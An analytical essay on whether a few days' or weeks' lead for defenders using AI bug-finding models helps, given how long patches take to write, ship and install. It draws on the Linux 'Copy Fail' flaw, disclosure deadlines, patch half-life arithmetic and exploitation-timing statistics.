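# Whether a lead of a few days in AI bug-finding helps defenders, given how long patches take to deploy

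## The lead, and the steps between finding a flaw and closing it

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make a computer do something it should forbid. Finding serious flaws used to require rare human skill, and AI models now do much of that work. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), Silvanovich described this change at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team now finds several a week in targets where it once found a few a year.

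Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so AI developers and governments have started to give defenders access to capable models before other people. The capability lead is the period in which defenders have a model better at finding or exploiting flaws than any that attackers can use. It tends to be short. A flaw stays open on a computer until somebody writes a fix (a patch), releases it and installs it there. The question is whether a capability lead of a few days protects anyone when those steps take longer.

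The leads in play run from days, in an embargo (an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready), to weeks, in early-access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a strong model ahead of general release. If leads of that size protect people, developers have good reason to stagger the release of each new model, and if they don't, staggering mostly keeps useful tools from the defenders who are not on the list. (The 30-day provision of US Executive Order 14409 concerns something else, namely notice from AI labs to the government, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out.)

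Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, is a good example from the spring of 2026. It lets anyone with a basic account on a machine take full control of that machine. The security firm Theori found it with an AI scanning tool, Xint Code, and reported it on 23 March. Linux's developers put a fix into the public source code on 1 April, but most people don't install Linux from that source code. They use a distribution, a packaged version such as Ubuntu or Red Hat. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity body, reported in its advisory *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that on 30 April no distribution had yet shipped the fix and a working attack program was already public. The flaw was therefore still open on most affected machines 38 days after Theori reported it. The fix took nine of those days to write and was public for the other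 29.

### From mistake to installed patch

| Step | Who acts | Copy Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The software's developers, unknowingly | Changes in 2011, 2015 and 2017 |
| Found | A researcher or an attacker, with or without AI | Theori, by March 2026 |
| Confirmed | The finder or an outside firm, then the maker | By 1 April |
| Reported | The finder, to the maker | 23 March |
| Fixed | The maker | 1 April |
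| Released | The maker, then each company that ships the code in its own product | Distributions, from about 30 April |
| Installed | Whoever runs the machine | One machine at a time after that |

The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw* reports that each of the three changes behind Copy Fail looked harmless alone, and that nobody saw the danger of combining them for nearly a decade. Flaws like this are fairly typical of what AI tools find. Anyone, including attackers, could have found it during that time.

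Confirmation matters more than it used to, because scanning tools produce suspected flaws in bulk. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, reproduce each suspected flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project). By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 suspected serious flaws and found that 165 were false alarms.

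After the report, the work passes to the software's maker. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, asks suppliers to set up processes to sort reports, repair flaws and assign each flaw a CVE, the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* dates that flaw's CVE to 22 April, three weeks after the fix, so administrators who track flaws by CVE could not look it up until then. Even afterwards the entry was easy to miss. According to a message on an Openwall security mailing list (2026), 168 Linux kernel CVEs received severity scores on a single Saturday, 25 April. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

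A fix is often released twice, first by the software's original maker and then by the companies that build on its code. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, named the delay between the two releases the "upstream patch gap". He distinguished it from the later patch gap, in which a fix is public but many systems don't yet run it. Copy Fail shows how the earlier delay arises. The first corrected versions of the Linux kernel, the system's core, were 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, according to heise online's *Linux vulnerability "Copy Fail" is already being attacked*. The four distributions on which Theori had tested the flaw ran 6.12, 6.17 and 6.18.8. Each distributor therefore had to add the fix to its older version, or move its users to a newer one, and test the result.

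Then somebody has to install the patch. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery infrastructure, does this well. It tests new kernels in staging data centres, rolls them out globally, and updates and reboots its edge machines on a four-week cycle. By contrast, Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* reports that people keep home routers for six to ten years, often long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The last two steps never happen for routers that no longer get updates.

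### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and withholds the details to give it time to produce a fix. In the older form, the maker also chose the publication date. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore set a limit of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed. The threat worked, and by July 2025 makers had missed the deadline, including a short grace period, for only 95 of 2,131 flaws. The resulting success rate of 95.5% measures the release of fixes, not their installation, for which the team from 2021 allowed a further 30 days before publishing details.

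According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the industry's 90-day disclosure convention assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds. For reports from 1 January 2027, it will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, with exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose repair requires changing an internet standard. The limit for flaws already under attack remains seven days.

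Project Zero is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws or lead some of them to give up on the deadline. Their worry has some basis, as Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic already holds reports of serious flaws that have gone unfixed past the old 90-day limit.

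The two policies differ on whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a delay of about 30 days so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich dropped the equivalent delay at Project Zero, arguing that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once and that waiting only creates a false sense of secrecy. Both can be partly right, since a skilled attacker with a good model probably gains little from a published write-up, while a less skilled one may gain a lot.

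### Zero-days and N-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when somebody found or attacked it. An N-day is one that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remains on unpatched systems. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

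The same flaw can be a zero-day for some victims and an N-day for others. A Russia-linked hacking group was exploiting a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program with several hundred million users, before the patch of 30 July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability*. Half a year later, Russian and Chinese state-linked groups and ordinary criminals were still using it. WinRAR has no automatic updates, according to Help Net Security's *WinRAR vulnerability still a go-to tool for hackers, Mandiant warns* (2026), so each user must download and install the new version. A defender with a better model in June 2025 might have found the flaw first and spared the early victims. A better model for finding flaws would have done very little for the later victims, because a patch was already available to them.

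Patches add to the problem by revealing the flaws they fix. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was, and in open-source software that comparison is public as soon as the developers commit the change. Google Project Zero has long treated a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure. Attackers were held back by the skill and money needed to turn knowledge of a flaw into a reliable attack (weaponization). Silvanovich now regards a delay of zero between patch and attack as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, releasing a patch protects the people who install it at once and raises the risk for everybody else.

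### A better model, a known flaw, a patch

People often conflate three things when they discuss a "defenders' lead": access to a better model (the capability lead), knowledge of a flaw that attackers haven't found, and a tested patch that defenders can install before attacks begin. Defenders can have a better model without knowing of any flaws, and even when they know of many, they may not have a patch for any of them.

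A lead in AI bug-finding helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to ship patches. Suppose a software company gets five days with a model that attackers lack. It has to point the model at the right code, weed out the false alarms, write a fix that doesn't break anything and ship it. If it has only a list of confirmed flaws by day five, its customers are no safer than before, and attackers who obtain the model on day six can start building the same list. If the company has shipped the fixes by then, its customers are safer once they install them.

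Many reported flaws aren't patched quickly. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It was early in the 90-day window, and some fixes had probably escaped the count, but Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. By the end of November it had counted 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In its own systems, where it controls every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix, the company had closed more than 18,000 issues. The two counts cover different kinds of flaws, so the ratio means little, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if access to a strong model were not the main limit on fixing flaws.

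A defender who knows of a flaw can sometimes protect systems without waiting for a patch by applying a mitigation, which blocks the attack without removing the flaw. For Copy Fail, CERT-EU advised administrators to switch off the affected kernel component until patches arrived, which most systems could do without harm. Knowing about the flaw was enough to protect those systems, though The Record noted that a workaround then circulating online failed on some distributions.

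### Measuring how fast patches go in

Researchers often describe how quickly a patch is installed by its half-life, the time in which half of the vulnerable systems are patched. If 1,000 servers have a patch half-life of ten days and the rate stays constant, the share still open after t days is 2^(−t/10), so 500 servers are open on day 10, 250 on day 20 and 125 on day 30. Attackers who need three days after the release to build an attack find 812 servers open, and those who need a week find 616. Giving defenders a better model changes these figures only if it gets patches onto servers sooner or slows the attackers' work.

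Real patching rates aren't constant. In data from the security firm Acronis, reported by SecurityBrief Asia, the median time to install Microsoft updates ranged from about four days to nearly 15, depending on the country, but in some countries the slowest tenth of machines took months. Routine updating apparently never reaches some computers, and a half-life doesn't describe them.

Censoring also makes average patching times look shorter than they are. A study has to end on some date, and a simple average leaves out flaws still open on that date because they have no patching time. Suppose a study follows ten servers for 30 days. Six get the patch, after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 15 days, and four are still open at the end. The average for the six is seven days. If the other four were all patched on day 30, the average for all ten would be just over 16 days, and the true average must be higher. Anthropic's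 May figure of two weeks to patch a serious flaw may well be too low for the same reason, since 455 of the 530 flaws had no patch to time.

A simple remedy is to report the share of flaws still open after a fixed number of days, which counts the unpatched ones too. The security firm Qualys did this with more than a billion patching records from 10,000 organisations. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63% over four years. The records cover only flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, which organisations have the most reason to patch quickly.

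## What timing models say a lead of a given length can buy

With a half-life in hand, it takes only a little arithmetic to estimate what a lead is worth. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 0 with a model that attackers lack. Attackers get the same ability on day L and find the same flaw at once. The fix takes F days. Installation then has a half-life of h days, except on a share c of systems that never get the patch. If L is longer than F, the share of systems with the patch on the day attackers catch up is

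(1 − c) × (1 − 2^(−(L − F)/h))

and otherwise it is zero, because there is nothing to install yet. The quantity L − F is the time the patch has been available when attackers arrive.

If a fix takes 14 days, the half-life of unpatched systems is 43 days, and every system is eventually patched, a 7-day lead ends a week before the patch exists and protects nobody. A 30-day lead leaves 16 days for installation, enough for about 23% of systems. The table gives the same calculation for other leads and assumptions.

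| Lead | Fix 14 days, half-life 43 days | Fix 60 days, half-life 43 days | Fix 14 days, half-life 2.1 days | Fix 14 days, half-life 43 days, 20% never patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 23% | 0% | over 99% | 18% |
| 63 days | 55% | 5% | over 99% | 44% |
| 180 days | 93% | 86% | over 99% | 74% |

These inputs are illustrative. The section on how long organisations take to install patches covers the 43 days, and the section on giving selected defenders a better model first covers the two-week fix. With a half-life of 2.1 days, 90% of systems have the patch within a week, roughly what good automatic updating would have to achieve.

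For leads of a few days, only the fix time matters. Suppose a software company could halve either its fix time, to 7 days, or the half-life of its customers' unpatched systems, to 21.5 days. With a 15-day lead, the faster fix protects 12% of systems and faster installation protects 3%. With a 30-day lead, the faster fix protects 31% and faster installation protects 40%. Both protect the same share with a 21-day lead.

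The zero for a 7-day lead is a little too low, though. In the base case, the fix comes out after 14 days and is installed on an average system 62 days later (the mean wait is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so attackers have 76 days to attack that system if they start on day 0 and 69 if they start on day 7. This 9% cut in exposure is a real gain if attackers work through their targets at a steady pace. If they scan the whole internet within hours of having a working exploit, the lead only delays the damage by a week.

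The formula also leaves out mitigations. When a mitigation works, F shrinks to the time it takes to write the advice. For example, switching off a kernel component worked for most systems affected by Copy Fail.

### Once the patch is public

So far attackers have learned of the flaw only through their own search, but a patch gives it away too. If they need W days to turn a public patch into a working exploit, the share of systems still exposed when they finish is

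c + (1 − c) × 2^(−W/h)

If W is half a day (the section on AI-made exploits covers the evidence for that speed), the half-life is 43 days and c is zero, about 99% of systems would be open. The fast updaters, with a half-life of 2.1 days, would still have 85% of their systems open.

Attackers can exploit a bug on day L, when they find it themselves, or on day F + W, when they have built an exploit from the patch, whichever comes first. Here L is the defenders' lead, F is the time to release a fix, and W is the time to turn that fix into an exploit, all in days. If the fix takes 14 days and the exploit takes half a day, attackers can use the patch by day 14.5, so a lead longer than that protects no more systems. A 180-day lead then protects under 1% of systems, compared with 93% if attackers could not learn from the patch.

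The large percentages in the table therefore also require that the models attackers already have cannot build an exploit from the patch. This is a much stronger condition than being unable to find the flaw, because an older model may well be good enough with the patch as a guide. If it is, the one remaining benefit of a lead longer than F is that it turns what would have been a zero-day into an N-day, which helps people who patch within hours.

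Exploits used to arrive more slowly. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) followed three flaws through incident reports that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University received between 1996 and 1999. It divides a flaw's life into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting means packaging the attack so that people with little skill can use it. Correction, publicity and scripting can come in any order after disclosure.

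In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before the reported intrusions, and attack scripts, more than disclosure, set off the mass attacks. One flaw was in phf, a directory-lookup program that came with two common web servers. Its discoverer disclosed it in February 1996, and advisories explaining the correction followed within weeks. An attack script appeared in June, and intrusions climbed in August and continued until November 1998. For BIND, the software that many of the internet's name servers run, the script took almost two months to appear and the intrusions lasted about six months.

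If those administrators had patched with a 43-day half-life, about 38% of systems would still have been exposed if the script had appeared after two months, compared with 99% if it had appeared after half a day. Slow patching has become more dangerous, even if nobody patches more slowly than before. An AI model that writes exploits on request serves the same purpose as the 1996 script, but for many flaws.

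The life cycle has no rates in it, so it can't show how much a lead helps. Its data are also incomplete, because organisations chose whether to report incidents, and Arbaugh and colleagues picked the three flaws with the most incidents, which rules out any flaw that administrators patched well. Still, the pattern they saw seems to be more than an accident of the histograms, since *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) fits the reported incidents for all three flaws with a single formula based on the time since exploitation began.

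### When nobody knows the length of the lead

A fixed day L is a convenience. Nobody who runs an early-access programme knows when attackers will steal, copy or build an equivalent model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes that date random. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute model at an average rate λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time τ. The probability that the defenders finish before both of the other events is

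μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, close to the one-in-nine limit for an endless window. Commey chose these pessimistic speeds to make a point. If deployment has a 43-day half-life, or an average of 62 days, and attackers also average 62 days, a 30-day window succeeds about 31% of the time and an endless one succeeds half the time. Both figures overstate the defenders' chances, because the formula has no separate fix time. It also leaves out leaks of the model from the selected recipients.

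*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes a similar race within a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The defender has one rate for discovering and neutralising a flaw before an attack and another for repair after a break-in. Combining discovery and neutralisation in one rate makes it easier to work out how much a defender should spend, but it hides the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it.

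*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the steps of attack and defense separately. An AI lab decides how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers while defenders use it. Each week, the defender tries to detect a flaw, build a patch, test it or ship it. Users install the patch gradually after it ships. The attacker tries to detect a flaw and build an exploit, or works backwards from a shipped patch. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

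Giving both sides the same model doesn't help defenders much in this game. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's overall losses barely change. If defenders get Mythos Preview first, the lab's best window is 12 weeks when one flaw is at stake and 24 weeks when two are. The 24-week window brings attack frequency back to 0.27. The defender's speed at building and testing patches affects the results more than anything the attacker does, which agrees with the simple formula's emphasis on fix time for short leads.

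The 168-day figure is less trustworthy than the direction of the result, and Landolt and colleagues say their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. They cite evidence that attackers now need only hours to turn a patch into an exploit, but a model with weekly rounds can't represent that speed. In the model, even an attacker with Mythos Preview has only a 29% chance per round of turning a patch into an exploit, or about one success every three and a half weeks.

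Their adoption curve is optimistic as well. They take an industry average of 63 days to remediate a flaw and treat it as the maximum, so the average system in the model waits only half as long and no system stays unpatched after day 63. The success rates come from a panel of five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, that turned benchmark scores into weekly probabilities. Varying those rates still left a pre-release as the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, but it doesn't test the weekly rounds or the adoption curve.

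### When both sides search harder

Most of these models follow one flaw, or two. A strong model finds a great many, and then it matters how far the attackers' finds overlap with the defenders'. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens as both sides put more effort into looking. Let a program contain N flaws, and let the attacker find A of them and the defender D, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

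A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Extra effort on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggested in 2019 that automated bug-finding would act like more effort on both sides.

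The formula's stated assumptions are that the two sides' finds are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that finds grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, because if tools steer both sides towards the same flaws, the defender will more often already have found what the attacker finds. That seems plausible when both sides run similar AI models. New flaws hurt the defender, because defenders who keep adding code may never reach the point where the balance turns to their advantage.

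Another assumption distorts the result more. The model treats a flaw as useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, which amounts to a fix time and a half-life of zero. If only a share p of systems has installed the patch when the attack comes, the number of flaws that work against a typical system is A × (1 − pD/N). In the base case, a 30-day lead gives 23% of systems time to install the patch. If each side finds eight flaws, the attacker then has 6.5 usable flaws instead of 1.6.

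The later phase, in which more searching helps defenders, can disappear. When both sides find x flaws, the attacker can use x − px²/N of them, a number that peaks at x = N/(2p). If p is below one half, that peak is beyond the total number of flaws, so the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found them all. With a 14-day fix and a 43-day half-life, p reaches one half only after a lead of 57 days. In this model, if the lead is shorter than that, more searching by both sides leaves a typical system worse off.

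Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, raise a different objection to the scaling argument. The argument assumes that defenders invest, and many organisations don't. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. They call organisations that lag behind "trailing-edge" and argue that these have so far been safe mostly because attacking them took scarce human labour. In the simple formula, such organisations have a long half-life and a large c, and a lead in bug-finding changes neither.

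Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it's useful to ask whether the balance favours offence or defence, since the goal either way is to shift it further towards defence. That is fair for setting policy goals, but a developer choosing a release date still needs to know whether a given delay would shift the balance enough to be worthwhile.

### When flaws queue for the same staff

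Patching teams can work on only so many flaws at once. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model this limit in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. Flaws appear at random, at a rate γ, and the defender discovers each one after a random wait, at a rate δ. One team patches them in order of discovery, at a rate μ. Because new flaws keep using up the team's capacity, the effective patching rate is only μ − γ. Meanwhile, attackers who are exploiting a flaw draw in others, so their number tends to grow at some net rate.

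The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attackers grow more slowly than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. In the paper's worked example the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate 0.25 and the effective patching rate 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits. Doubling the AI capability of both sides raises the three rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Patching is now fast, but discovery has fallen behind the attackers and the average has no limit. (Individual flaws don't suffer infinitely many exploits. A few that stay open for a very long time drag the average up without bound.)

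The same formula can show what a lead would do if only the defenders improved. Doubling the discovery rate alone cuts the average from 34 exploits to about 16. Doubling the team's patching speed alone cuts it to about 5, because γ already takes up most of the team's capacity, so the effective rate rises sixfold. Doubling both brings the average below 1. A better bug-finder helps in this example, but a good deal less than an equal improvement in patching. If the initial discovery rate were lower, improving discovery could help more than improving patching.

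These are long-run averages for a permanent advantage, so they don't measure the benefit of a lead of a few days. The model also assumes that a completed patch removes the flaw everywhere at once, so it leaves out deployment time. The unlimited average depends on attackers recruiting each other indefinitely. In a second version, Cosandal and colleagues let attackers' interest in a flaw fade.

Another limitation of their queue is that every flaw eventually enters it, so faster discovery never adds to the team's long-run workload. In practice, a new AI model can find years' worth of old flaws within weeks. Suppose defenders find five flaws on day 0 and one team fixes them one at a time, taking 14 days each, so the patches come out on days 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70. With a 63-day lead and a 43-day half-life, the average protection across the five flaws is 27%, compared with 55% for a single flaw.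 With a 30-day lead, the average is 5%, nearly all of it from the first patch.

Faghani (2026) calculates in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* when such a backlog starts to grow. If a team can repair ten flaws a week and its present tools find four that need action, the backlog grows without limit once AI makes discovery more than two and a half times faster. Teams then also sort reports less well, and serious flaws wait behind minor ones. In a simulation of 260 connected systems with discovery running eight times faster, doubling repair capacity reduced the measure of compromised systems to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83, although the paper's abstract gives the most prominence to such segmentation in networks built around hubs.

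Faghani's warning about discovery follows partly from an assumption in the model. The model counts only flaws that defenders know about and haven't repaired toward the risk of a break-in, as if attackers could see every report the defenders receive. This assumption is too pessimistic for a private list of findings but about right once the patches are public. The capacity threshold doesn't depend on it and holds for any team.

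Equal speed-ups don't solve the problem either, according to Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. If AI quadruples the rates at which flaws arrive, are patched and are attacked, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks happen four times as often.

Yun and colleagues also checked the smooth curves that nearly all of these models use against 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, recorded between 2016 and 2024. The records cover the time from a flaw's discovery to its fix, but not deployment. The exponential curve implied by a constant half-life fitted badly, scoring 1.34 on a standard measure of misfit for the first 64 weeks, against 0.42 for a curve with a heavier tail. Very long delays were far more common than the exponential curve predicts.

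The 14-day fix in the simple formula is therefore best treated as a typical case. Some flaws take much longer to fix, and for those even a 180-day lead may run out before there is a patch to install.

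## How soon attackers exploit flaws: records from real intrusions

The timing models have to assume when attacks begin. Security firms that investigate break-ins have measured this for years, usually as time-to-exploit, the time from a patch or disclosure to the first known attack. Their recent figures include minus seven days, five days and 80 days. These figures are compatible because each firm studies a different set of flaws and measures the time between different events.

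Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, measures the mean time from the release of a patch to the first attack, counting attacks before the patch as negative times. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. It reached −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

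The five days are a median from the *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) by Rapid7, another security firm. Rapid7 looked at each year's new flaws that had a severity score of 7 to 10 and that CISA later added to its KEV catalog, and measured the time from CVE publication to KEV listing. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5.

VulnCheck, a firm that tracks attacks on known flaws, added 884 entries to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its own. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) found that attackers exploited 28.96% of the 884 on or before the day their CVE was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from publication to the first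 evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80.

| Source | Flaws in the sample | Time measured | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Flaws that Mandiant and Google know attackers used | Patch to first known attack | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7 | Severe flaws published that year and later in CISA's KEV catalog | CVE publication to KEV listing | Median of 5.0 days (2025) |
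| Garrity (VulnCheck) | Every flaw with its first evidence of attack in the period, however old | CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |

VulnCheck's median is so much longer because its list includes old flaws. About 26% of the 2025 entries were between a month and a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared, and 36% were more than a year old. Rapid7's method leaves out nearly all of the flaws more than a year old.

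### What a mean of minus seven days measures

An average can combine very different cases, so the −7 doesn't show that attackers usually have a week's start on the patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes Mandiant's 2023 sample of 138 flaws, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days, exploited before a patch existed, and 41 were N-days, exploited afterwards. The mean was plus five days. If it covers all 138 flaws, and each zero-day contributed zero days or fewer, the N-days must have averaged at least 17 days, so attackers took weeks to exploit many of them.

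The mean can also fall without any attacker getting faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and N-days 40 days after it. If half the flaws in the sample are zero-days, the mean is 10 days after the patch. If 80% are zero-days, it is 8 days before the patch. The share of zero-days could rise because attackers come to prefer them or because investigators get better at spotting them.

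A few extreme cases can also skew the mean. Suppose attackers first exploited five of ten flaws on the day of the patch, three 10 days after it, one 20 days after it and one 120 days before it. The mean is −7 days, though attackers exploited only one of the ten flaws before its patch. The median, zero, would be a better guide here. Rapid7's figures are skewed in the other direction. The mean is 28.5 days and the median is five, which implies that a small number of flaws had very long delays.

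The drop in Rapid7's mean may partly come from missing late listings. If Rapid7 counted every listing up to the time it wrote the report, flaws from 2024 had a year longer to collect late listings than those from 2025, which would make 2024 look slower. If it stopped counting at the end of each calendar year, the two years are comparable, but both leave out the slowest cases. The median is less sensitive to missing late listings, so its fall from 8.5 days to 5.0 is better evidence than the halving of the mean.

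The dates are rough. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, some of the 138 dates are estimates because victims and vendors often don't publish the date of first exploitation, or give only a month or a quarter. Rapid7 counts the time until CISA lists a flaw. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock points out that such lists don't show when attacks began, so attackers were probably faster than Rapid7's five days suggest.

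All of these averages also cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so the mean of minus seven days would be a poor forecast for a flaw picked at random from a scanner's output.

Attackers still often exploit flaws before a patch is available. Help Net Security reported that the three flaws Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025, in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all started as zero-days. The evidence that attackers are steadily getting faster is weaker. VulnCheck found almost no change in overall timing between 2024 and 2025, and in early 2026 the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of disclosure was the same as two years earlier.

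### In 2026, the growth was mostly in N-days

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August 2026, provides the best evidence on what changed as AI tools spread. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled in that time, from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11.

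Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. This increase made up about 60% of the growth, although zero-days were still the larger group. August was unusual, with 22 zero-days, while the other seven months of 2026 averaged a little over nine, hardly more than in 2025.

One possible reason, according to Google's analysts, is that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools compare product versions, patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The counts alone can't confirm this.

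VulnCheck's data show much less change. Garrity found that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 196 for the 2024 group and 194 for the 2025 group. VulnCheck's list is several times longer than Google's, and a third of its 2026 entries are flaws in content management systems, mostly plugins for the website software WordPress. Google's list probably leans towards products that professional intruders care about. Google's data also run two months longer, into the worst month for zero-days. It's quite possible that attacks on important products sped up in 2026 while most small-scale website attacks carried on as before.

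In one of Google's cases, an AI research agent from Hacktron AI, working without human direction, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software for company networks. Within four days of the public disclosure a hacking group was exploiting it, and by day seven five more groups had joined in. They stole data and installed further malware. If customers had been patching with a 43-day half-life, 94% of systems would still have been vulnerable on day four, compared with 27% for a half-life of 2.1 days.

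Defenders found the flaw with an AI tool before any known attack, which is the aim of an early-access programme. That may have prevented a zero-day, but attackers still broke in after learning from the disclosure where to look.

### Most flaws never come under attack

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and by other counts the 2026 total was already more than double the total for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

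Garrity calculated that figure by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of those exploited flaws are years old, so the result isn't the probability that a new flaw will be exploited, which nobody can know yet for 2026's flaws. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and has fallen since, mostly because the number of CVEs grew quickly. Zero Day Clock avoids dividing the two counts. The CVE programme now lets more organisations issue identifiers, so the number of CVEs would have grown even if the number of dangerous flaws hadn't.

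The share is about the same for flaws found with AI. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. Project Glasswing had led to 126 published CVEs by then, and attackers had used one of them. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. Most of these flaws are also only months old. The count covers only reported flaws, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

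Google's analysts found that half of the vulnerabilities they judged likely to be AI-discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on the target machine from elsewhere. The analysts attributed the difference largely to researchers pointing AI agents at critical software. That seems right, and it means that defenders who choose their targets well during a lead are likely to find flaws that are more serious than average.

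If attackers exploit only 1.4% of flaws, most of the work that defenders do during the lead will close flaws that nobody was going to use. If they fix flaws in order of discovery, the few that matter will wait behind the rest. In the earlier example of five flaws and one repair team, identifying the flaw attackers would want and fixing it first would raise its protection from the average of 27% to 55%.

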